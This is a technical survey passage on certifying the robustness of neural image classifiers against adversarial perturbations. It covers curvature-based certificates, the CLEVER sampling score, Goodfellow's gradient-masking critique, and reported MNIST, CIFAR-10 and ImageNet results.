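g(x + δ) = g + ∇g(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian at some point between x and x + δ. The middle term is at least −Gs and the last term is at least −½Ks². The margin after the step is therefore at least g − Gs − ½Ks², which stays positive until s reaches

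(√(G² + 2Kg) − G) / K.

This is a certified radius. For a bound in the other direction, take the step straight against the gradient. The middle term is then exactly −Gs and the last is at most ½Ks², so the margin is at most g − Gs + ½Ks². If G² is at least 2Kg, this expression falls to zero at

s = (G − √(G² − 2Kg)) / K,

and the boundary distance cannot be larger than that.

Now divide both bounds by the first-order radius g/G. The results depend on K, g and G only through the ratio κ = Kg/G²:

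(√(1 + 2κ) − 1)/κ and (1 − √(1 − 2κ))/κ.

With g = G = 1 the first-order radius is 1 and κ equals K, so the table gives the bounds themselves.

| κ = Kg/G² | Certified radius | Upper bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.916 | 1.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.732 | none |
| 10 | 0.358 | none |
| 100 | 0.132 | none |

Over a path as long as the first-order radius, the gradient can change by up to Kg/G, which is κ times its norm at x. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies g, G and K by ten and leaves κ unchanged. When κ is small, the first-order radius is wrong by at most a fraction of about κ/2 in either direction. When κ is large, the certified radius approaches √(2g/K), which does not depend on the gradient. The certified radius equals this value where the gradient is zero and the first-order radius is infinite.

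These bounds are the tightest that follow from g, G and K alone. The function 1 − t − ½Kt² has g = G = 1 at t = 0 and reaches zero exactly at the certified radius. The function 1 − t + ½Kt² reaches zero exactly at the upper bound if K is at most 0.5. For any larger K it never reaches zero, so there is no boundary, although the first-order radius is still 1.

Two functions from the linear section, both with margin 3, K = 2 and a boundary at distance 1, show the gain over a Lipschitz certificate. For 4 − t² at t = 1, the curvature certificate is exactly 1, while the best local Lipschitz certificate is 0.82. For t² − 1 at t = 2, the bracket runs from 0.65 to 1, while the Lipschitz certificate is 0.58. The Lipschitz bound uses the steepest slope in the ball, here G + Ks, for the whole path. But the slope builds up gradually, so by Taylor's theorem its average over the path is at most G + ½Ks.

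Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive both closed forms for any p-norm, with the dual norm of the gradient in place of G. They call the upper bound an attack certificate, because it proves that an adversarial example exists within that distance without running an attack. With several rival classes, each bound is the smallest of its values over the rivals, leaving out those for which the upper bound does not exist. Entesari and colleagues also give a condition under which the curvature certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate g/L. With one rival it simplifies to

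K ≤ 2L(L − G)/g.

For g = G = 1 and L = 3, any K up to 12 gives a certificate at least as good as the Lipschitz one. If L is barely larger than G, the gradient at x is nearly as steep as it is anywhere, and only a very small K would improve on the Lipschitz certificate.

Both closed forms require only that the gradient change at a limited rate, so the network doesn't need a second derivative everywhere. Entesari and colleagues give the exponential linear unit as an example. In its usual form it returns z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z, so its slope is continuous but its second derivative jumps at zero. ReLU units don't meet the requirement because their slope itself jumps at zero.

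### Curved scores and curved boundaries

K measures how much the score bends, not how much the decision boundary bends. Suppose the input has two pixels and the decision boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with the predicted class inside. One margin function with this boundary is g(x) = 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the origin. At a point with |x| = 0.5, the margin is 0.75 and the gradient norm is 1, so the first-order radius is 0.75, but the true distance to the boundary is 0.5. The margin function g(x) = 1 − |x| has the same boundary. At the same point, its margin is 0.5 and its gradient norm is still 1, so the first-order radius is exact.

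The boundary's curvature in a tangent direction u is the absolute value of uᵀHu divided by the gradient norm, both taken at the boundary. It equals 1 for both functions because the boundary is a circle of radius 1. The functions differ in their second derivative along the normal, the direction in which a perturbation has to go. That derivative is −2 for 1 − |x|² and zero for 1 − |x|. It changes the slope on the way to the boundary but has no effect on the boundary's shape.

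The first-order radius can also be wrong when the boundary is flat. The margin e^(1 − x₁) − 1 is zero on the line x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 0, its value is about 1.72 and its gradient norm is about 2.72, which gives a first-order radius of 0.63, while the true distance to the boundary is 1.

Curvature certificates, by contrast, do well on the first circular score and badly on the second. For 1 − |x|², K is 2 and the certified radius is exactly 0.5. For 1 − |x|, the gradient reverses at the centre of the circle, so K is infinite and the formula certifies nothing. Restricting the bound to a ball around x that excludes the centre gives a radius of at most 0.29. A plain Lipschitz certificate gives the exact 0.5, because the gradient norm is 1 everywhere. Some 1-Lipschitz networks are designed to produce a score of this kind, equal to the distance from the boundary.

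### Following the gradient to the boundary

One way to remove the error from a curved score is to keep the gradient's direction but find the distance to the boundary by evaluating the network along it. Let t(x) be the distance from x, in a straight line against the gradient at x, to the first point where the margin is zero. It is 0.5 for both circular scores and 1 for the flat boundary, which is the true distance in all three cases. This distance can be too large when the gradient at x does not point away from the nearest boundary point.

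An elliptical boundary illustrates the size of the error left by curvature. Let g(x) = 1 − x₁² − 4x₂² and x = (0.6, 0.2). The margin is 0.48, the gradient norm is 2, and K is 8.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Closed-form curvature certificate | 0.177 |
| Boundary distance | 0.185 |
| Distance along the gradient, t(x) | 0.188 |
| First-order radius | 0.240 |

The first-order radius is 30% too large, while t(x) is only 2% too large. Most of the error therefore comes from the score's curvature, and very little from the wrong direction.

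Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove how large the remaining error can be near the boundary. Let d be the boundary distance. For each factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input closer than σ to the boundary satisfies

d ≤ t ≤ ρd.

The left inequality holds because the path ends on the boundary. The right one follows from two facts about smooth functions. Close to the boundary, the gradient at x makes an angle of less than α with the gradient at the nearest boundary point p. Within a small ball around p, the boundary also lies inside a thin slab around its tangent plane at p, with half-thickness β times the ball's radius. If that radius is d, the path from x against the gradient crosses the whole slab after a length of less than (1 + β)d/cos α. The margin has the opposite sign on the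 far side of the slab, so the path must have met the boundary. With β = cos 2α, the factor (1 + β)/cos α simplifies to 2 cos α, which is ρ.

That choice of β gives the thickest slab for which the crossing still happens inside the ball, and so the largest neighbourhood the argument permits. With it, however, the factor never falls below √2. Nearer the boundary, α and β can both be small, and the same argument gives a factor close to 1.

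The theorem lets us use t to test whether any perturbation smaller than ε changes the prediction, provided that ε is smaller than σ. If t is below ε, such a perturbation exists. If t is above ρε, none exists, because an input with d below ε would lie within σ of the boundary and so have t below ρε. If t is between ε and ρε, the test is inconclusive.

The guarantee depends on the value of σ. The proof uses a compactness argument to show that some positive σ exists, but this does not give its value, so Brau and colleagues also derive a lower bound for it. They assume that the margin has derivatives of every order, that the boundary lies in a bounded region, and that the gradient is never zero on the boundary. They acknowledge that networks do not satisfy these assumptions in general, but argue that a suitable smooth function can replace the network on the inputs of interest. Certifying a particular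 ReLU network would still require showing that the smooth function has the same boundary as the network.

*RAT* (2025) uses similar distances to detect images that a network has misclassified. It has two methods, neither of which gives a certificate. The slower one, RR-BS, doubles the size of a Fast Gradient Sign Method attack until the prediction changes, then refines the size by bisection. This gives an upper bound on the infinity-norm distance. The faster one, RR-Fast, skips the search. It computes the derivative in the attack's direction at x alone, derives a radius for each rival class, and takes the smallest. This estimate is still subject to the full error from the score's curvature.

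### Making the nearest-point problem convex

In the elliptical example, the closed-form certificate was 4% too small because it used the worst-case curvature in every direction. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use curvature bounds to search for the nearest boundary point, and sometimes to prove that they have found it.

The problem is to minimise ½‖y − x‖² over all inputs y with g(y) = 0. This is hard because the boundary can have any shape. Singla and Feizi therefore drop the constraint and add a multiple η of the margin to the objective:

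D(η) = minimum over all y of ½‖y − x‖² + η g(y).

On the boundary the added term is zero, so the objective equals half the squared distance. The minimum over all inputs cannot exceed the minimum over the boundary alone, so for every η, D(η) is at most half the squared distance to the boundary. Whenever D(η) is positive, √(2D(η)) is therefore a certificate, and maximising D over η gives the largest one. This maximisation is the dual of the original problem, with η as the multiplier.

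The difficulty has now moved into computing D(η), which for most η is as hard as the original problem. Curvature bounds identify the values for which it is easy. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of g lie between m and M at every input, with m negative and M positive. The Hessian of the objective is the identity matrix plus η times the Hessian of g, and none of its eigenvalues is negative as long as

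−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m.

In this range the objective is convex, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Only positive multipliers are useful, because a negative one makes D(η) negative. If K is the only bound available, the useful range is from 0 to 1/K.

Let y* be the minimiser at the best multiplier. If g(y*) = 0, then y* is a boundary point, and half its squared distance from x equals D. Since D is a lower bound on this quantity for every boundary point, no boundary point is nearer and the certificate is exact. Checking whether g(y*) = 0 takes one evaluation of the margin. In the elliptical example, the best multiplier is about 0.057, well below the limit of 1/8. The minimiser is (0.677, 0.368), which lies on the ellipse at the true distance of 0.185.

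If the margin at y* is still positive, the multiplier has reached the upper end of its range. Singla and Feizi report the distance from x to y* in this case too, which is a valid certificate, although √(2D) would be larger. With the same K, √(2D) is also never smaller than the closed-form radius, because g lies on or above the parabola g − Gs − ½Ks² everywhere, and replacing g in the dual by that parabola gives exactly the closed form. Solving the dual requires an iterative optimisation for each image.

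The conditions for a minimum explain when the check succeeds. At the nearest boundary point, the step from x has length d and runs along the gradient, so the multiplier must equal d divided by the gradient norm there. This multiplier lies in the convex range if −m times d is at most that gradient norm. This is nearly the same as requiring κ to be at most 1, except that the gradient is taken at the boundary instead of at x. The result is therefore most likely to be exact for inputs close to the boundary and for networks with small curvature bounds.

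Singla and Feizi tested this in 2020 on fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The penalty in the table adds a multiple of the bound K to the training loss.

| Layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Provably closest point found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.77% | 2.24% |
| 2 | yes | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 | no | 98.52% | 0.12% |
| 3 | yes | 97.60% | 22.59% |
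| 4 | no | 98.22% | 0.01% |
| 4 | yes | 95.24% | 19.53% |

These points are the closest ones on the boundary between the predicted class and the class with the second-highest score. Certifying the prediction as a whole requires the same computation for every other class.

The method has a counterpart for attacks, which searches for the lowest margin within a ball of radius 0.5 around x. Its dual problem is convex for every multiplier of at least −m, and the solution is provably the worst perturbation if it lies on the surface of the ball. Without the penalty, this condition held for 5.05% of inputs to the two-layer network and for no inputs to the two deeper networks. With the penalty, it held for every input to all three. Singla and Feizi also train networks on the perturbations this method finds, which they call curvature-based robust training.

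### Bounding the Hessian layer by layer

All these certificates need a value for K, or for m and M, that holds at every input. Singla and Feizi obtain it from an exact formula for the Hessian. For hidden layer k, let Bₖ be the matrix of derivatives of its pre-activations with respect to the pixels, and let fₖ be the vector of derivatives of the margin with respect to the layer's outputs. Then

∇²g = Σₖ Bₖᵀ diag(fₖ ⊙ σ″(zₖ)) Bₖ,

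where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit thus adds the product of three quantities: the bend in its activation function, the effect of its output on the margin, and the outer product of its input gradient with itself.

To bound the sum, let a be the largest slope of the activation function and h its largest absolute second derivative. For tanh these are 1 and about 0.77. The norm of Bₖ is at most

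rₖ = aᵏ⁻¹ ‖Wₖ‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖,

and multiplying the absolute values of the later weights, with a factor a for each activation passed, bounds the entries of fₖ. Calling the largest of these entry bounds sₖ, the curvature bound is

K = h Σₖ rₖ² sₖ.

For a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, a first weight matrix of norm 5, and output weights that differ between the two classes by at most 2, K is 0.77 × 25 × 2, or about 38. Doubling the first layer's weights would quadruple K.

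The factor rₖ enters squared, and it contains the product of weight norms that makes global Lipschitz certificates loose. Singla and Feizi compared K with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found at test images, which is a lower bound on the true maximum, and found that the gap widened with depth. For two-layer networks, they used a tighter method that sets each unit's second derivative to its own extreme value and computes the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the two resulting matrices.

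The effect on certificates is severe. The next table gives the mean certificate over 150 correctly classified MNIST images, again for sigmoid networks. CROWN, in the last column, uses bounds on slopes instead of curvature.

| Layers | Training | Accuracy | Curvature certificate | CROWN certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 98.37% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | penalty on K | 98.08% | 0.847 | 0.325 |
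| 3 | standard | 98.37% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | penalty on K | 97.71% | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | standard | 98.39% | 0.0045 | 0.195 |
| 4 | penalty on K | 97.41% | 1.053 | 0.406 |

Both methods give lower bounds on the same distances, so the true mean for the standard four-layer network is at least 0.195, and the curvature certificate is too small by a factor of at least 43. With a penalty that lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, the curvature certificate becomes more than twice as large as CROWN's. The increase from 0.0045 to 1.053 does not measure how far the boundary moved, since the standard network's true distances may be far above both of its certificates. Much of the increase could come from a tighter K, and Singla and Feizi did find that the gap between K and the measured eigenvalues became much smaller under the penalty.

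The comparison with other training methods depends less on this question, because each network in it was trained to suit a certificate. At radius 1.58, curvature-based robust training certified 69.79% of MNIST test images for two-layer networks and 53.19% for four-layer ones. The best results from two methods that train on convex or interval bounds were 44.96% and 44.66%, respectively. Curvature-based training also had higher ordinary accuracy, at 98.68% against 89.49% for two layers and 95.60% against 90.17% for four.

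A bound on the curvature near x could be much smaller than a bound that holds for all inputs. For a standard two-layer sigmoid network, such a local bound raised the mean certificate from 0.501 to 0.585. With robust training and a penalty, it raised the mean only from 1.571 to 1.605. In deeper networks, a local version of the layer-by-layer bound gave no significant improvement, because it still multiplies the worst first and second derivatives of all the layers.

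The matrix Wₖ of a convolutional layer is enormous for a whole image, so Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, avoid building it. They rearrange the entries of the convolution filter into a small matrix in four different ways, take the smallest of the four norms, and multiply it by the square root of the number of positions in the filter. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the result was at most about 1.55 times the exact norm in every layer except the first, where it was 1.8 times. For a single hidden layer, K grows with the square of this norm, so a norm that is 1.55 times too large makes K about 2.4 times too large.

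They applied the bound to a small MNIST network with one convolutional layer of five filters. Without a penalty, the curvature certificate averaged 0.177, compared with 0.150 for CNN-Cert, an earlier method for convolutional networks. With the mildest penalty, the averages were 0.843 and 0.214, but accuracy fell from 98.35% to 94.85%. Tripling the penalty raised the average curvature certificate to 0.916 but lowered the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 75.26% to 72.89%, because the loss of correct predictions outweighed the gain from larger certificates.

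### Composing the bound from simpler functions

Entesari and colleagues bound K without a formula for the Hessian. If a network first applies a function u and then a function v, the chain rule gives its matrix of derivatives as the product of theirs. When the input moves, either factor can change while the other stays bounded, which leads to

K(v after u) ≤ Lip(v) K(u) + K(v) Lip(u)²,

where Lip is a Lipschitz constant. Applying the rule to one layer after another gives a bound for the whole network. The functions may have several outputs and may include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and convolutions need no special treatment.

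The rule also shows why the curvature bound can grow quickly with depth. If every layer has curvature bound 1 and Lipschitz constant 2, the bounds after one, two, three and four layers are 1, 6, 28 and 120. If the Lipschitz constant is 1 instead, they are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Entesari and colleagues therefore recommend 1-Lipschitz layers when training with a penalty on K. For other networks, they replace the product of layer norms with a tighter Lipschitz bound. On a six-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty, their K gave larger certified radii than the earlier layer-by-layer bound when both were used in Singla and Feizi's dual method.

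A second improvement is to fix one of the two points in the definition of K at x, since Taylor's bound depends only on how far the gradient at other points can differ from the gradient at x. Entesari and colleagues call the result an anchored constant. For the function tanh itself, the anchored Lipschitz constant at 2 is below 0.582, while the global one is 1. In the circular example with g = 1 − |x|, the ordinary K is infinite, but the anchored one at |x| = 0.5 is 4, because the gradient reverses, a change of 2, just beyond a distance of 0.5. The certified radius is then 0.31, slightly larger than the 0.29 from a ball that avoids the centre. In fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, anchoring made the computed bounds on both slope and curvature significantly smaller.

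Entesari and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on their bound and compared them with two Lipschitz-based methods. CRM trains a network to have large Lipschitz certificates, and SLL builds a network from 1-Lipschitz residual layers. The last three columns give the percentage of test images certified at each radius.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
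| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| 6 fully connected layers | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
| 6 fully connected layers | curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

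The penalty increased certified accuracy at every radius. It lowered the 1-Lipschitz network's ordinary accuracy by four points. The convolutional network's ordinary accuracy fell much more, from 79.95% with standard training to the 61.15% in the table. The fully connected network's did not fall, but it was only 61.89% to begin with.

Entesari and colleagues also computed the attack certificate on another six-layer fully connected network, with 56.19% accuracy. It existed for 808 test images, about one in seven of those the network classified correctly. For the rest, the computed κ was above 0.5 for every rival. At radius 36/255, the attack certificates proved 645 images vulnerable, so at most 49.74% of the test images could be both correctly classified and robust. The curvature certificate guaranteed this for 47.16%. An ordinary gradient attack gave a tighter upper bound of 48.46%, but the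 attack certificate requires only the margin, the gradient and K.

A single number K treats every direction as equally curved. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, instead bound the Hessian over a region between two matrices, N from below and M from above, so that

g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ + ½ δᵀNδ ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ + ½ δᵀMδ.

In the elliptical example, N and M can both equal the true Hessian, which has −2 and −8 on its diagonal, and the bounds then equal g. Sharifi and Fazlyab use such bounds to enclose all the outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs. When the set is too large for the bounds to be tight, they split it and expand the network around a new point in each part. Halving the radius of a region divides the quadratic term by at least four, but it only halves the error of a bound with a fixed Lipschitz constant.

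## CLEVER: estimating the largest gradient by sampling

In 2018, useful lower bounds on the boundary distance existed only for MNIST and CIFAR networks. Nobody could compute a good bound on the gradient over a ball for the much larger ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant L(R) from the gradients at random points instead. They called the resulting score CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, and presented it as the first robustness score that does not depend on an attack and works for any neural network classifier.

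### The algorithm

For an input x, a rival class and a norm, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin g at each point by back-propagation, take its dual norm, and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood. Its upper end point â is the estimate of L(R).
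5. Return min(R, g(x)/â).

The last line is the local Lipschitz certificate with â in place of L(R). The numbers come from the 2018 experiments, which also set R = 5. The score against all rival classes is again the smallest of the individual scores. ImageNet has 999 rivals for each image, so computing all the scores takes a lot of computation. On the project's GitHub page, *CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues suggest using the second most likely class as a rough substitute.

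One batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, on a single graphics card. At that speed, 500 batches take about 42 minutes for one image and one rival class.

### What the extreme value fit assumes

No sampled gradient norm can be larger than L(R), so the largest one approaches L(R) from below. The margin is divided by the estimate of L(R), so an underestimate makes the radius too large. How far the sampled maximum falls short depends on how much of the ball is steep. If the steepest region fills a millionth of the ball's volume, there is about a 60% chance that all 512,000 points miss it.

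Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate beyond the sample. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles to a definite shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel and Fréchet families have no upper limit. The reverse Weibull family has one, the location parameter a:

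G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Since the gradient norm is bounded, Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family and read a as the local Lipschitz constant.

Boundedness alone does not justify this choice, because the maxima of a bounded variable tend to a Gumbel distribution if values near its upper limit are rare enough. The theorem also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient is constant in each linear region, so its norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for one hidden layer. With enough draws, the maximum almost certainly equals the largest of these values, and its distribution collapses to a point. Real networks have too many regions for any feasible sample to reach this limit, and a reverse Weibull curve may still fit the maxima well.

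Weng and colleagues checked the reverse Weibull fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between a fitted distribution and the data. At the 5% level, the test did not reject the fit for at least 93% of images on every network, and for more than 99% on most networks. These rates overstate the support for the fit, because the test is lenient when the parameters are fitted to the same data, and it only covers the range of the observed maxima, while L(R) may lie well above them.

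The extrapolation is hard because images have many pixels. Suppose the gradient norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball. The share of the ball where the norm is within s of the peak value is then proportional to s^(d/2), so the shape parameter c is d/2. The typical shortfall of the largest of n samples shrinks like n^(−2/d). For MNIST, with d = 784, a thousand times as many samples would reduce the shortfall by less than 2%. When c is in the hundreds, a reverse Weibull distribution is also almost identical to a Gumbel distribution, which has no end point, so the maxima barely determine where the end point lies.

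This also limits what one can learn by taking more samples. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500, and they suggest doubling the number of batches until the score settles. A settled score means the fit is stable, but the estimate may still be far from L(R).

The score also depends on where the sampled points fall. In d dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 2⁻ᵈ of the volume, about 10⁻²³⁶ for MNIST. Practically all points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 therefore lie at a distance of almost exactly 5 from the image, whereas the attacks on ImageNet networks needed 2-norm perturbations of less than 1. The sample can include points with large gradients that no relevant perturbation reaches, which lowers the score. It also leaves out points near x, which can raise the score.

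### The results of 2018

Weng and colleagues tested eleven networks. Four were trained on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Each set of four had a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One defence, defensive distillation, retrains the network on the class probabilities of an earlier network. The other, bounded ReLU, caps the output of each unit. The three ImageNet networks were Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

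CLEVER scores were compared with the results of two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and an iterated version of the Fast Gradient Sign Method, both of which succeeded on every image. For two choices of rival class, the table gives the average 2-norm of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation and the average CLEVER score. The averages cover up to 500 images for the small networks and 100 for the ImageNet networks.

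| Network | Attack, random rival | CLEVER | Attack, second most likely class | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
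| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In most rows the score is below the attack's perturbation and within a factor of three of it, which was remarkable for ImageNet networks at the time. But in four of the 22 pairs the average score is larger than the average perturbation, once by a factor of 2.3. A successful perturbation is at least as large as the distance to the tie with that rival, so in these four cases the score must exceed the true distance for at least some images.

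For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues found that the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for at most 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the rival. They report that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. These percentages are minimum error rates, because a score below the attack's perturbation may still be above the true distance. In the infinity-norm, no score on these three networks exceeded an attack's perturbation. The scores were much smaller than the perturbations, with 0.002 for ResNet-50 with a random rival, against 0.012 for the better attack.

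CLEVER did far better than an older method by Wood and Zhang (1996), which fits the same distribution to slopes between pairs of sampled points. For the MNIST convolutional network with a random rival class, the older method estimated an average minimum perturbation of 9.6, but the attack needed only 2.0. The slope between two points reflects only the gradient's component along the line between them. For a random direction, this component is typically about 1/√d of the gradient's length, or 1/28 for MNIST, so slopes badly underestimate the Lipschitz constant in high dimensions.

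### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking makes the score fail in the same way as gradient-based attacks. Gradient masking occurs when the gradients at or near an input are small or uninformative even though an adversarial example is close. The attacks then fail, so a network can look robust when it isn't.

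His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. A version with one pixel t shows how it works. Suppose the margin is 1 − 10t, so the boundary is 0.1 away from t = 0. The staircase rounds t up to the next multiple of 1/255 before the margin is computed. The prediction then changes at about t = 0.098, so the network is no more robust than before. But the new margin is flat except at the jumps, and a random point almost surely misses all of them. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is zero and the score equals R, however large R is.

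CLEVER is only meant for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a share ρ of each step, their slope is 10/ρ. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, all 512,000 sampled points miss the ramps with probability 99.5%. With many pixels, the ramps must be narrower still, because each pixel has its own. For any fixed number of samples, narrow enough ramps make the score almost certainly wrong.

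This example does not contradict the theorem behind the score. The true Lipschitz constant is 10⁹ on any ball that contains a ramp, and dividing the margin by it gives a radius of 10⁻⁹, which is a valid but useless certificate. The sampled score only estimates that bound, and "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," as Goodfellow put it. The example refutes the claim that the sampled score is a lower bound on the boundary distance.

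He also argued that the conditions of the theorem never hold exactly on a computer. Computers round every number to finitely many bits, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. A more practical case is a sigmoid unit driven so far into its flat part that its gradient rounds to zero. The algorithm does not detect this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

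Masked gradients were common in the defences of the time. Athalye and Carlini (2018) found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, where CLEVER also appeared, relied on obfuscated gradients. They define these as a special case of gradient masking. Masking can also arise without a staircase or other special layer. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites adversarial training with single-step attacks as one cause, because it can produce a network whose loss a linear function approximates poorly. It also treats masking as a matter of degree, which makes masking harder to rule out.

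### The reply and the second paper

On GitHub, Weng and colleagues called the objection "not applicable to our paper". They wrote that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know every layer of the network. Software computes the gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the network's formula. Because it does not compare outputs at nearby inputs, rounding does not turn every gradient into zero.

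Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses the scores before the final softmax, so softmax saturation does not affect it. They add that CLEVER samples many points around the image, so it is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. For layers without a useful gradient, such as a staircase function, CLEVER can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and Carlini developed for attacks. The network applies the transformation h on the forward pass, but back-propagation treats h as the identity because h(x) is close to x.

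They tried this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with two transformations: reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression.

| Average 2-norm score | Second most likely class | Random rival | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so with BPDA they no longer make the network look more robust.

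The reply is right that automatic differentiation avoids most rounding problems, but it does not answer the main objection. Using the scores before the softmax does not help with saturated units in hidden layers. BPDA requires the user to know which layer masks the gradient and to have a good substitute for it, and there is no such layer if training itself has flattened the network around the data. Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows the cause of the masking can remove it, but he was concerned about users who don't know the cause.

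The theorem also no longer covers a score computed with BPDA, since a network with a staircase function in front has no Lipschitz constant. On a scale of 0 to 255, 3-bit colour leaves eight levels 32 apart, so changing a pixel by 1 can change the network's input by 32. An attacker could therefore need a much smaller change than the score suggests. Even so, O'Reilly advertised an October 2018 talk by one of CLEVER's authors with the claim that the score "effectively estimates a certified attack lower bound".

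The second paper also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the closed-form curvature certificate, with K set to the largest Hessian norm in the ball, and caps the result at R. Weng and colleagues estimate K as before, by sampling points and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. At each point they compute the Hessian norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. Underestimating K again makes the radius too large.

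On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, the average first- and second-order scores were 0.024 and 0.026 for the second most likely class, 0.049 and 0.036 for a random other class, and 0.057 and 0.051 for the least likely class. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations of 0.101, 0.264 and 0.310, respectively. The second-order score was larger for 82% of images with the second most likely class, but for only 24% with a random other class. This fits the theory, because curvature matters less when the margin is small. A larger score is an improvement only if it is still below the true distance, which sampling cannot establish.

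### Accuracy and ranking

The theorem holds, but CLEVER's score is not a bound, so it can serve only as an estimate or as a way to compare models. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) compares CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant with exact values computed by a mixed-integer solver, which is feasible only for tiny networks. For networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on infinity-norm balls of radius 0.1. Dividing a margin by that estimate gives a radius 59% larger than the exact constant would. The largest sampled gradient was 42% too low, so the extreme value fit corrected only a small part of the error. For networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, the largest sampled gradient was 33% too low and CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

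None of these networks had a staircase or any other device to mask gradients, so ordinary sampling error alone can make the estimate too high or too low. On the digit networks, CLEVER took 21 seconds, while Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds to compute a proven upper bound that was 63% too high.

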